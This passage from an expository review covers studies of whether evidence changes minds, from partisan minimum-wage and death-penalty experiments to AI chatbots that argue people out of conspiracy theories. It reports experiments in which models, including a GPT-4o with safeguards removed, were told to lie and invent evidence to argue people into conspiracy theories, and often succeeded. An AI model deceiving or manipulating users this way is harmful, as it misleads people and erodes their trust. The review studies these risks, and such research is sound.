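Even if backfire is rare, partisans might still ignore evidence against their views. Guess and Coppock tested this by giving people evidence for one side of a dispute or the other and comparing how far each camp moved. The 1979 study couldn't make this comparison because every student read the same mix of evidence for both sides.

Guess and Coppock showed 1,170 people recruited online two short videos about the minimum wage, after asking for their views in an earlier survey. Some people saw two videos in favor of raising it, some saw two against, and some saw one of each. Afterward, they were asked what the federal minimum, then $7.25 an hour, should be. The table gives the change in the preferred wage relative to people who saw one video from each side, adjusted for background and earlier opinion.

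| View before the videos | Two videos for a higher wage | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of a higher wage | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| People in between | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| Supporters of a higher wage | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

All six changes are in the direction the videos argued for, though the 60-cent rise among opponents is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Opponents moved less than supporters in both directions. Bias against unwelcome messages can't be the only explanation, because opponents also responded less than supporters did to the videos on the opponents' own side.

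A second experiment returned to the death penalty with 683 people who clearly supported or opposed it. Each person read two research reports, and each report found that executions reduced crime, that they increased it, or that the data showed no clear pattern. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, supporters and opponents alike ended up about one point higher if both reports found a reduction than if both found an increase.

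The third test was harder because it ran shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, during a heated national argument about guns. It used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people. Evidence for or against gun control barely changed a combined measure of their policy preferences. The only clear change was among supporters of stricter laws, whose support fell by about 7 percentage points after they saw evidence that such laws don't work. Backlash theories predict that these people would become more determined instead.

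Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages could hide a few individuals who moved away from the evidence, and they suspect that backlash may still occur where opponents routinely insult each other. More broadly, they found that people in different camps respond to the same information in the same direction and often by similar amounts. Coppock later wrote a book on the subject, *Persuasion in Parallel*.

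Opposing groups often move in parallel, which helps to explain why facts can look useless when they aren't. Suppose supporters of a policy average 6 on a seven-point scale and opponents average 2. After a new study counts against the policy, both groups drop by half a point, to 5.5 and 1.5. Both have responded to the evidence, but they are still four points apart, so someone who looks only at the gap will conclude that neither group did. People can also disagree after updating on the same evidence in the same Bayesian way. If the evidence halves everyone's odds that a claim is true, a person who was 90 percent confident in it goes to 82 percent, and one who was 20 percent confident goes to 11 percent.

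### What corrections leave in place

In a 2015 poll, 42 percent of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that such beliefs can persist even if corrections work, partly because corrections seldom reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3 percent of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers show participants the correction.

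Another limit is that people can accept a correction and still keep the opinion that the false belief seemed to support. Nyhan and Reifler joined Wood and Porter in testing a correction of a statement by Donald Trump about crime. It reduced the false belief whichever candidate people supported, but it did not change their opinion of Trump. People often reinterpret such facts, for instance by changing whom they blame for a bad economy or by distrusting the source. Nyhan adds that results on this point vary. Earlier experiments on other subjects also had mixed results. In one that Nyhan and Reifler describe, telling Illinois residents the facts about welfare did not change their opinions on welfare policy. But when the researchers who ran that experiment asked college students how much of the federal budget went to welfare and immediately told them the right answer, the students' opinions did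 change. Correcting people's estimates of the number of immigrants had little effect on their attitudes toward immigration.

Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment measured both factual beliefs and policy attitudes in the same people. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment moved equally on whether executions deter crime, by about one point. On whether they favored capital punishment, supporters moved 0.7 points and opponents only 0.2. The opponents' resistance need not be irrational, because someone who believes that the state should never kill has no need to change her mind when she reads that executions reduce crime.

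Vaccine studies probably provide the best surviving evidence for something like backfire, though it rests on what a subgroup said it planned to do. In a 2014 experiment by Nyhan, Reifler and others, people accepted the correction that the measles vaccine does not cause autism, but those most averse to vaccines then said they were less likely to vaccinate. A flu vaccine study had a similar result a year later. A study that measured only beliefs would have counted these corrections as successes.

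The effects of corrections can also fade. In April 2011, Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate to answer the rumor that he was not a native-born American. Belief that he was born in America rose at once but was back at its earlier level by 2012. The effects Guess and Coppock found on views about the minimum wage and the death penalty lasted at least ten days but shrank somewhat. By contrast, the corrections that Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested were still working well after three weeks, on average across 21 false claims. One exception, in the second experiment, was the claim that Marmite is mainly meat. People believed it slightly more three weeks after the correction than before it, though the difference could be due to chance. The corrections may have lasted well on average partly because participants heard few of the claims again in the meantime, whereas politicians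 and commentators kept repeating the rumor about Obama. Nyhan argues that a steady flow of congenial claims from trusted party figures does more than any psychological resistance to restore false beliefs.

Corrections typically remove only part of a falsehood's effect, even when researchers measure beliefs immediately, according to a meta-analysis that Nyhan cites. People go on drawing conclusions from a claim after learning that it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Suppose a newspaper reports that a restaurant closed because of food poisoning and later retracts the story. A reader may remember the retraction and still hesitate to eat at the owner's next restaurant. The poisoning explained why the place had closed, and the retraction gave no other explanation. Nyhan also reports that corrections have improved accuracy when they offer an alternative cause.

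The 2010 experiments could not have detected whether a false claim still affects beliefs after a correction, because every student read the misleading statement, with or without the correction. Detecting that requires a third group that never sees the claim. John Bullock included one in each of three experiments in 2007, which Nyhan and Reifler describe. He gave some people a political claim, then discredited it, and compared them with people who had heard neither the claim nor the correction. In all three experiments, the people who had heard the claim still held different beliefs from those who hadn't.

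Continued influence puts the truth at a disadvantage whenever the falsehood arrives first. If a false story raises belief by 10 points and the correction lowers it by 7, 3 points remain, but a study that compares only people who have heard the story will report only the 7-point drop. The other two limits, fading and the gap between facts and opinions, affect false claims as well as true ones. The effect of a false statistic about crime may also wear off in a month, or the statistic may change what someone believes about crime without changing how she votes. These two limits therefore weaken both sides, unless true and false beliefs fade at different rates.

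### Responding to evidence and recognizing the truth

Most of the studies that refuted the backfire effect gave people only true corrections, so they could not measure a truth advantage. A fact-checking study is like the Great Wall experiment run with only the true case. That version would have found the same 14-point move toward the truth whether the false case could move people by 14 points, by 11 or not at all.

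The corrections may have worked because people weighed the content and were persuaded by good reasons and accurate data that a liar would have struggled to match. Or people may have trusted a short, confident text with a respectable source, in which case a false correction in the same style would have worked about as well. The corrections in the three-week study were around 60 words long. The one about Marmite stated that manufacturers make it from yeast extract, and cited the BBC on its history. Few participants could have known whether a correction citing the BBC for a beef stock recipe was any less accurate.

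Guess and Coppock's experiments come closest to testing whether people move toward the truth or only toward the evidence they see, because some of the evidence was invented. The graphs on gun control were attributed to "Kramer and Perry (2014)", an academic article that does not exist. The death penalty reports contained fabricated data, and the same two research designs were used whether a report found that executions reduced crime or increased it. Readers moved toward whichever finding they saw. The two findings cannot both be right about executions in general, so one set of readers moved away from the truth. As with the invented trial of a plant extract, few readers would have known enough to notice the fabrication.

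These experiments leave open whether truth has an advantage. Researchers still dispute whether executions deter crime, and the right level for a minimum wage depends partly on values, so nobody can say which movements were toward the truth and compare their size with movements away from it. Persuasion in parallel fits the optimistic and pessimistic readings equally well, since reasonable people who respect evidence and credulous people would both move in the same direction when they see the same studies.

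Argument can favor truth only if people respond to evidence. If nobody's beliefs shifted, true and false cases would be equally ineffective. If corrections routinely backfired, people with the most accurate evidence would do the most damage by presenting it. Larger studies have made both possibilities unlikely, at least for factual beliefs measured soon after people read a short text.

In ordinary life, credulous readers can also end up better informed. Professional fact-checkers look into a claim before writing about it, so someone who believes everything they write will usually move toward the truth without judging any of the arguments correctly. Readers don't have this protection when a model is told to defend an assigned answer. A model's success in talking people out of conspiracy theories is evidence only that it can persuade them of the truth.

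To decide between the two readings, researchers have to give some participants a false correction, written with the same care as the true one.

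## AI dialogues that argue people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether facts change minds. Many psychologists think people believe them because the belief meets a need, such as feeling in control or special, that evidence doesn't address. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), proposed a simpler reason why earlier corrections had failed. Believers often know more about their theory than the skeptics who argue with them, and two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence. A standard rebuttal therefore misses much of what convinced any one believer, whereas a model can answer whatever a particular person brings up. *Science* published their experiments, which later won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize from the journal's publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Science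 flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

### A conversation about one person's theory

The participants were Americans who take online surveys for pay. Each described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence or events that had led them to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated their belief in that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers analyzed only people who had named an actual conspiracy theory, accepted the summary as accurate and rated their belief at 50 or more.

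A computer then randomly assigned 60 percent of participants to discuss their theory with the model. The other 40 percent discussed the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. In the conversations about conspiracy theories, the model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the participant to give up the belief. Each of these conversations opened with the participant's own account of the evidence. Three rounds followed, and the conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. Participants then rated the same sentence again.

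Average belief fell by only 1 percent in the first experiment's control group and 3 percent in the second's, where participants had unrelated conversations instead of arguments.

### How far belief fell, and for how long

In the first experiment, in January 2024, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group (95 percent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). The original analysis covered 774 people. The second experiment, with 1,553 people, found a difference of 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). In that experiment, the researchers dropped an opening questionnaire about popular conspiracy theories, which might have suggested theories to participants, and disabled pasting so that participants could not submit chatbot-written text. A smaller study with less attentive respondents found a difference of 11 points.

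The most often quoted result from this work, a fall of about 20 percent, is relative to people's initial belief, so someone who begins at 80 ends at about 64, still on the believing side of the scale. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, called the study an important step forward but noted that most people still believed the theory afterward. He thinks the needs behind the belief also remain, and compared conspiracy theories to junk food that leaves people hungry.

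The researchers surveyed the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from their ratings right after the conversation. Corrections often wear off faster, as happened with corrections about Obama's birth certificate. About a third of participants missed the two-month survey, but even if all of them had gone back to their old beliefs, a 16.8-point effect among the rest would leave an average effect of more than 11 points.

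All these numbers are self-reported, and participants may have told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. The control conversations don't rule this out, because nobody in the control group heard arguments against their theory before reporting their belief again. The two-month result makes politeness a less likely explanation, since participants would have had to keep it up that long.

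The researchers also tried to measure behavior. They had GPT-4 Turbo write petitions opposing each participant's theory and asked participants whether they wanted to sign. But many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. Someone who thought the government was hiding aliens received a petition for more government transparency about aliens. At least two outside raters checked each of 404 petitions, and only 199 were judged to oppose the theory by a majority of their raters. The researchers discarded the measure, which left only stated intentions. After the conversations, people said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promote their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory, which was low to begin with, did not change significantly.

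### Committed believers and other theories

If conspiracy beliefs meet a need, the people who care most about them should be the hardest to persuade, and they were. The conversations lowered belief by 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4, among those who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. The drop was 9.1 points among the tenth of participants who believed the most conspiracy theories in general. Belief also fell less among people who distrusted AI or public institutions. The conversations still lowered belief in theories that people have political reasons to defend, by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 for theories about Covid-19. The researchers caution that people who take paid surveys may be less attached to their theories than those who join conspiracy groups or go to their events.

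The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that were not discussed. In the first experiment, participants rated 15 popular conspiracy theories before and after the conversations. Average belief in them fell by 3.1 points among people who had argued with the model about their own theory, and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, average belief among those who had argued with the model was still 2.5 points below its starting level. Belief in theories that participants had believed at the start fell more, by 9.4 points, but it also fell by 3.3 points in the control group, so the conversations can account for only about 6 points of that drop.

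The facts in the conversations don't easily explain this spillover, since learning how NASA filmed the Moon landings is no reason to change your mind about Princess Diana's death. Perhaps people who discover that the evidence for one theory is weaker than they thought become warier of similar evidence elsewhere. Participants may also have realized that the researchers hoped to see less belief in conspiracies and answered accordingly. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

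### Errors in the data, and attempts to repeat the result

In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the article. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had told the journal that the published analysis code did not apply the screening criteria as described, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. They reran the analysis from the raw data and reported results that matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

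In September 2026 the researchers added corrected files to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The number of people who pass screening drops from 774 to 748 in the first experiment and from 1,553 to 1,346 in the second, but the summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20 percent that lasts two months. The results in points given above come from the original analysis and may change somewhat with the correction. The error looks more embarrassing than damaging, partly because other people have now reproduced the effect. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had done so in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

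The researchers also opened a public website, debunkbot.com, where anyone can argue with the model. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) found that 61 percent of the site's users became less certain of their theory, 23 percent did not change and 17 percent became more certain. The most common pair of certainty ratings, given by 9 percent of users, was 100 before the conversation and 100 after it. The users were far from typical, since about two thirds were Democrats or leaned that way, and more had a doctorate than had stopped at high school. The site also has no control group, so the increase in certainty among 17 percent of users could be a backfire effect or only the ordinary instability of ratings that Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured.

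### What does the work

Besides presenting facts, the model responds patiently, politely and seriously to the participant's reasons, and people may trust it because it seems impartial. Any of these could lower belief in the conspiracy theory without the participant weighing any evidence.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, varying how GPT-4 conducted it. The effect survived most of the changes, but the version that withheld facts and evidence worked less well, which suggests that politeness and general persuasive skill were not enough to produce the full effect. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, cite the experiment as showing that factual content is the main cause of the effect. Their study, with 1,224 participants, extended the method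 to conspiracy theories about Jews, some of them centuries old.

The same facts might also fail to persuade if they came from a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They had 955 people talk for two rounds with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, and varied whether the model wrote in a more human style. Belief fell by 10 points among the 506 people who had named a conspiracy theory, and by 5 points among the 449 who had named some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference.

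Not everyone believed the "expert" label. In their closing comments, 45 percent of the people given the label described their partner as human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people abandoned the study when they thought they were talking to an expert (47.5 percent, against 42.7 percent), but the result held even assuming that no one who left had changed their mind.

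An independent team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that the AI label did matter. They pointed out that the most common topic in the 2024 study was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which affects few people's lives today. They recruited 554 Americans and Britons who had negative views of the Covid-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory for three rounds. Belief fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and rose by 0.8 in a control group. Twelve percent of those who knew ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the control group.

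A third group thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretense, the researchers delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Belief in this group fell by about 13 points, nearly twice as much as with the AI label, although the model had the same instructions in both cases. Participants who thought their partner was human also rated them as more neutral.

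Some of this gap may come from whom the researchers excluded. They dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, a test that nobody with the AI label could fail. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. About 180 people remained in the human-label group. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, the group's average fall would have been about 9 points, much closer to the 7 points under the AI label. That assumption is pessimistic, and part of the difference is probably real. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots and are especially cautious about health. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) similarly reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing for the consensus view of academic economists when people thought it politically biased.

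Facts and the listener's opinion of their source both seem to matter, as Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance would predict. Participants in the "human" group heard much the same case as those in the AI group but gave it more weight.

Facts also seem to work better in a conversation than on a page. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, researchers recruited 789 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Five rounds of conversation with a model reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations more than a fact sheet or an unrelated conversation did. That is about half the effect in the second 2024 experiment (0.79) and a third of that in the first (1.15), perhaps because there was less to say against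 a theory a few days old. The researchers repeated the test after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the fact sheet contained 15 pieces of information with citations, while the chatbot chose evidence to suit each person's reasons and said when not enough was known. A conversation also holds people's attention for longer than a fact sheet, so the comparison can't show that the tailoring caused the larger effect.

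### When the theory was true

In almost all of these conversations, the model argued for the true position. For the 2024 study, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims the model made in a set of example conversations covering each of the 11 main kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false. This check assessed whether each claim was accurate, but not whether the model left out evidence for the other side.

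The instructions that Dollman reproduces from the website tell the model to be persuasive and use simple language, but don't mention truth. GPT-4 Turbo probably stuck to facts because its developers had trained it to, and because the facts happened to support the conclusion it had to defend. The same instructions might produce less accurate arguments from a model without that training, or on a question where the facts contradict the assigned conclusion.

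The second case was tested by accident in the 1.2 percent of conversations where the participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. The model had the same instructions to argue against it. Belief in these true theories rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The difference in effect between the true and the false theories was clearer, at 20.6 points, with an interval from 8.0 to 33.1.

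Taken at face value, that difference is a large truth advantage, since the same model with the same instructions talked people out of false beliefs but not true ones. However, 1.2 percent of the sample is only about 26 people, and some of them were in the control group. The model may also have only partly followed its instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's training data must have included a lot about MK Ultra, and a model trained to be accurate may well have acknowledged that the program existed.

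For other theories, it is unclear which side is true. Dollman tried the website with the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which experts still dispute. He found the model friendly and rather evasive until he asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the theory. Its answer was the most convincing thing it told him. If his belief in the theory had fallen by 10 points, the change would have been recorded in the website's data as a successful debunking, though nobody could say whether he had moved toward the truth.

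Random assignment and the control conversations make it very likely that arguing with the model caused the fall in belief. That is strong evidence against the theory that conspiracy believers can't respond to evidence. But like the fact-checking studies, the experiments didn't test an equally skillful argument for a false claim, and a version of the conversation without facts isn't a substitute for one. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand called the difference between persuasion toward true and toward false content a key outstanding question. They thought lies might make arguments more compelling, in which case a model with fewer restrictions could be more persuasive than the one they used.

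## AI dialogues that argue for and against the same conspiracy theory

Two years later, the three researchers and six colleagues took up that question by having the same model argue both for and against conspiracy theories, with matching instructions and the same kind of listener. Costello and colleagues call arguing for a conspiracy theory "bunking". In the first two of their four studies, bunking worked about as well as debunking. It should have done clearly worse if the 2024 conversations had worked because people can tell a good case from a bad one.

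### Leaving the side to chance

Participants read a short explanation of what a conspiracy theory is, then described one they were unsure about and gave their reasons for half believing it and for doubting it. A model screened these answers and prompted anyone who sounded convinced either way to try again. As in the 2024 study, a model then condensed the theory into one sentence for the participant to rate from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75.

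A computer randomly assigned half of the participants to a model that would argue for the theory and half to a model that would argue against it. The instructions told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Each participant could send up to ten messages, then again rated the sentence they had rated before the conversation. Participants whose model had argued for the theory then learned that it might have misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims.

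One participant was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails", supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft, to control people's behavior. The model endorsed the theory and invented evidence for it. By the end, the participant was writing about the need to stand up to people in power. Their belief in the theory had risen from 49 to 99, a change few other participants came close to.

Starting with unsure people avoids comparing believers with skeptics. If a model lowered believers' belief in a theory by 12 points and raised skeptics' by only 6, the gap might come from how much each group trusts official sources rather than from which side was true. Participants also chose their theories before being assigned an AI that argued for or against those theories, so only chance could give one side the easier ones.

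Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. The researchers had a separate model judge whether the persuader's first real reply argued for its assigned side. The persuader did so in 97 percent of bunking conversations and 98 percent of debunking conversations, so refusals can't be masking an advantage for either side. The check covered only that reply, so the persuader could have softened its case later.

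### Average belief moved about equally far

Study 1 had 1,092 participants. Study 2 repeated it with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o. Despite its safeguards, the standard model argued for the theories just as readily, in 97 percent of conversations. The table gives the average belief change in points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. A negative truth advantage means the case for the theory moved people further than the case against it.

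| | Rise after bunking | Fall after debunking | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, safeguards removed | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | −1.5 (−4.0 to 1.0) |
| Study 2, standard model | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 1.0 (−1.7 to 3.6) |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Section 1's warning about small studies applies less here because the intervals are fairly narrow. Combining the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a truth advantage of about −0.3 points (interval roughly −2 to 1.5). The 3-point advantage in the Great Wall example falls outside that range. A smaller advantage could still exist, but it would be much less than the 12 or 13 points that a persuader gained arguing either side.

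Both effects appeared across many kinds of conspiracy theory, though their sizes varied. In exploratory analyses of Study 1, bunking also raised belief in theories that the conversation had not covered, and debunking lowered it. The spillover in the 2024 study had looked like people becoming more careful about evidence in general. That explanation is less convincing because hearing a case for one false theory also made people more open to others.

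Study 4 ran the comparison with models newer than GPT-4o, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. These kept their standard safeguards, and the instructions again allowed lying. Costello and colleagues found no consistent truth advantage across the models, which could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for the theories. One model could still have had an advantage that the others lacked, and the study could easily have missed a modest one. If the researchers divided the roughly 1,270 participants evenly among four models and two sides, each group had about 160 people. Assuming that individual belief changes varied as much as in Study 1, the interval around a single model's truth advantage would extend 4 to 5 points in each direction. Study 4 therefore provides better evidence that models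 other than GPT-4o can argue people into false theories than it does about small differences between the sides.

Costello and colleagues had no control group to measure drift in people's ratings. In a second experiment in *Just the facts*, with 903 people, belief fell by 1.4 points among those who talked with a model about something unrelated. If the unsure people in Study 1 also drifted down by 1.4 points, the effect of bunking was 15.0 points and that of debunking 10.7, so bunking moved people 4.3 points more. If they drifted up by the same amount, debunking moved them 1.3 points more. Any downward drift was probably smaller in Study 1, because people in the other experiment started at about 81, and very high ratings tend to fall a little when people give them a second time.

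### The largest changes favored truth

The exception to this balance in Study 1 was that more people moved 40 points or more after debunking (16 percent) than after bunking (7 percent). If the two groups were about the same size, those shares represent roughly 87 and 38 people. Costello and colleagues conclude that bunking convinced many people that their theory might have some merit, while debunking convinced a smaller number to abandon theirs more completely.

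The greater number of very large changes after debunking is the study's best evidence for a truth advantage. But because the average changes were about equal, everyone else must have moved less after debunking than after bunking. Suppose the changes of 40 points or more averaged 50 points in both groups. In the debunking group, they would account for 8 points of the 12.1-point average, leaving an average change of about 5 points among the other 84 percent. In the bunking group, they would account for 3.5 points of the 13.6-point average, leaving about 11 points among the other 93 percent. On these figures, most listeners moved about twice as far toward the false side after bunking as toward the true side after debunking.

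Which pattern matters more depends on how the beliefs affect behavior. Someone who is only slightly more inclined to think that the Moon landing was faked will probably do nothing about it, so the people who change their minds completely matter more. But a campaign to lower vaccination rates could succeed by making many parents slightly more doubtful.

Part of the difference in large changes may come from the rating scale. People who start above 60 can't rise by 40 points, and those who start below 40 can't fall by 40. The average starting rating in Study 1 was 55, so more people probably had room for a very large fall than for a very large rise. That could explain a modest difference, but probably not one of more than two to one unless very many people started just above 60. Comparing only people who started between 40 and 60 would settle this, since they could all move 40 points in either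 direction.

### What listeners thought of the two persuaders

The case for expecting truth to win depends on listeners being able to tell strong arguments from weak ones. Participants in Study 1 rated the bunking model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale). They also said that the bunking model gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale) and was more collaborative. They rated the two models as about equally unbiased, although the bunking model was allowed to make up evidence for a theory that was almost certainly false.

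Study 2 had the same pattern, with gaps of broadly similar size. One sentence in the paper about the pooled ratings puts the debunking model ahead, but this conflicts with the abstract and the results of both studies, so it is probably a wording mistake.

People's general trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and 0.37 after debunking. The difference was statistically significant in Study 1 but not quite in Study 2. If people trusted AI according to how accurate it had been with them, their trust would have risen more after debunking.

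These ratings are weaker evidence than the belief changes, since people tend to speak well of arguments that have just convinced them. But this tendency can't fully explain the bunking model's higher ratings, because the debunking model was about as convincing. Costello and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Participants had picked theories that they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgment while the bunking model confirmed it. Claims that contradict people's expectations may also seem more informative to them, and invented facts are always new to the listener.

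### Responding to what looks like a fact

Costello and colleagues think that people respond to evidence, but that a claim presented as fact may persuade them whether or not it is true. If so, a model that can produce many such claims for either side would be about equally persuasive on both.

*Just the facts* gives this reading some support. The version that withheld facts and evidence lowered belief by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 points for the usual version. Without facts, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and asked people to think about the victims of the events in question. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Friendly tone seems to have contributed little, since a version told only to inform people was much less warm than the usual one but lowered belief by 11.6 points. Most participants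 whose belief fell said the model's facts and logic had persuaded them.

The facts in those conversations were mostly accurate, but the experiment couldn't show whether their accuracy mattered. Studies 1 and 2 suggest that it mattered little. Guess and Coppock's readers also moved toward whichever fabricated finding they were given. Listeners in all these experiments seem to have been reasonable in one respect, since detailed and relevant evidence moved them more than sympathy did, but they seem to have had no good way to tell whether the evidence was real.

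The equal effects could have different causes, though. Debunking might work through evidence, and bunking partly through novelty and the pleasure of having one's suspicions confirmed. Testing bunking conversations without facts would help separate these explanations. If they had a much larger effect than the 3.8 points that debunking achieved without facts, something besides apparent evidence would be helping the false side.

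### Whether conspiracy theories are a fair test

The experiments treat the case against each conspiracy theory as the true side, but some conspiracy theories are true. The researchers had a model with live web search rate each participant's theory, and it rated 91 percent as false, 2 percent as true, and the rest in between. With these proportions, the true and unclear theories would hide only a small part of any advantage that truth gives a persuader. Suppose that advantage is 3 points, and that it helps debunking when the theory is false, bunking when it is true, and neither when the matter is unclear. The study would then find an advantage for debunking of 0.91 × 3 − 0.02 × 3, or about 2.7 points.

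A more serious problem is that the true side almost always attacked a theory that the participant half believed, while the false side affirmed it. If people accept agreement more easily than disagreement, or like having their suspicions taken seriously, bunking would have an advantage unrelated to truth. A 3-point advantage for truth and a 3-point penalty for disagreeing would cancel out, producing the equal averages that Costello and colleagues found. True conspiracy theories could separate the two effects, but they made up only 2 percent of the sample, or about 20 theories in Study 1.

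*Just the facts* suggests that disagreement does little to weaken debunking. Belief fell by 11.9 points when the conversation was presented to participants as a debate, compared with 10.9 in the usual version. But that experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, and a penalty of 3 points could be enough to hide a real truth advantage. The paper also found no sign that the novelty of the arguments matters much. People who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their beliefs about as much as everyone else. However, the participants were firm believers, while those in the bunking study were in doubt.

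The choice of conspiracy theories as the topic could also favor truth. David Rand, who worked on both the 2024 and 2026 studies, told The Wall Street Journal that conspiracy theories are "particularly vulnerable to evidence" because most of them are highly implausible and the truth makes more sense once people hear it. He also told New Atlas that models can draw on a lot of debunking information about the classic theories. If he is right, the true side had an unusual advantage in these experiments and still wasn't more persuasive on average.

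On the other hand, the theories people know about have already spread. Many have attracted decades of argument in their favor, and each participant chose one they couldn't dismiss. A false claim picked at random, such as that Portugal has no coastline, would probably have been much harder to defend. This second consideration seems to matter more for this sample, because every participant had in effect ruled out the theories that sounded absurd to them. The results therefore apply more to attractive falsehoods, which are also the ones anyone is likely to pay a persuader to defend, than to falsehoods in general.

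Questions with one true and one false answer avoid the problem of yes and no, because the persuader has to assert something whichever side it argues. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, wrote 30 such questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants chose one of two answers to each question and said how confident they were. For some questions, they then talked with a model that argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. These questions should especially favor truth, since a listener can often check an argument about probability or logic during the conversation. Even so, Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence of a truth advantage. The problem of yes and no therefore can't be the main reason truth gained so little.

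### The best case for a truth advantage

The same experiments offer the best support for a truth advantage, since persuaders did better when they argued for the correct answer, but only with participants who were already very confident in their own answers. People who are sure of a correct answer often have a reason for it that a persuader for the wrong side has to overcome, while people who are sure of a wrong answer have more often made a mistake that somebody can point out. If that explains the result, the truth advantage came from what listeners already knew.

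Jones and colleagues also tested a hint that showed participants only which answer the assistant considered correct. Correct hints were no more persuasive than incorrect ones, however confident people were. This suggests that truth's advantage depended on the arguments.

Costello and colleagues kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75, which left out the listeners in whom Jones and colleagues found an advantage. That made the comparison fair, but it may have removed most of what makes argument favor truth in ordinary life. Most people probably have no doubts about whether the Earth is flat, and would bring some knowledge to a conversation with a model that said it was. Debunking works on firm believers, who moved 10.9 and 14.6 points in the two experiments of *Just the facts*, about as far as the unsure participants. The missing comparison is with bunking aimed at firm skeptics.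 If a model could raise their belief by only 3 or 4 points, truth would have a large advantage among people with settled views, who are the majority for many theories.

Defenders of argument can also object that these conversations fell well short of Milton's free and open encounter and Alexander's ideal conditions. Each participant heard only one side, from a persuader that was allowed to make things up, and had nobody to object on their behalf. Study 3 gives this objection some support. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, bunking lost about two thirds of its effect, while debunking kept nearly all of it.

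That is the strongest evidence for a truth advantage in the four studies, and it comes from changing the model's instructions. The listeners were the same kind of people as before, and none could see which instructions their model had received.

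## Invented facts, and true facts chosen to mislead

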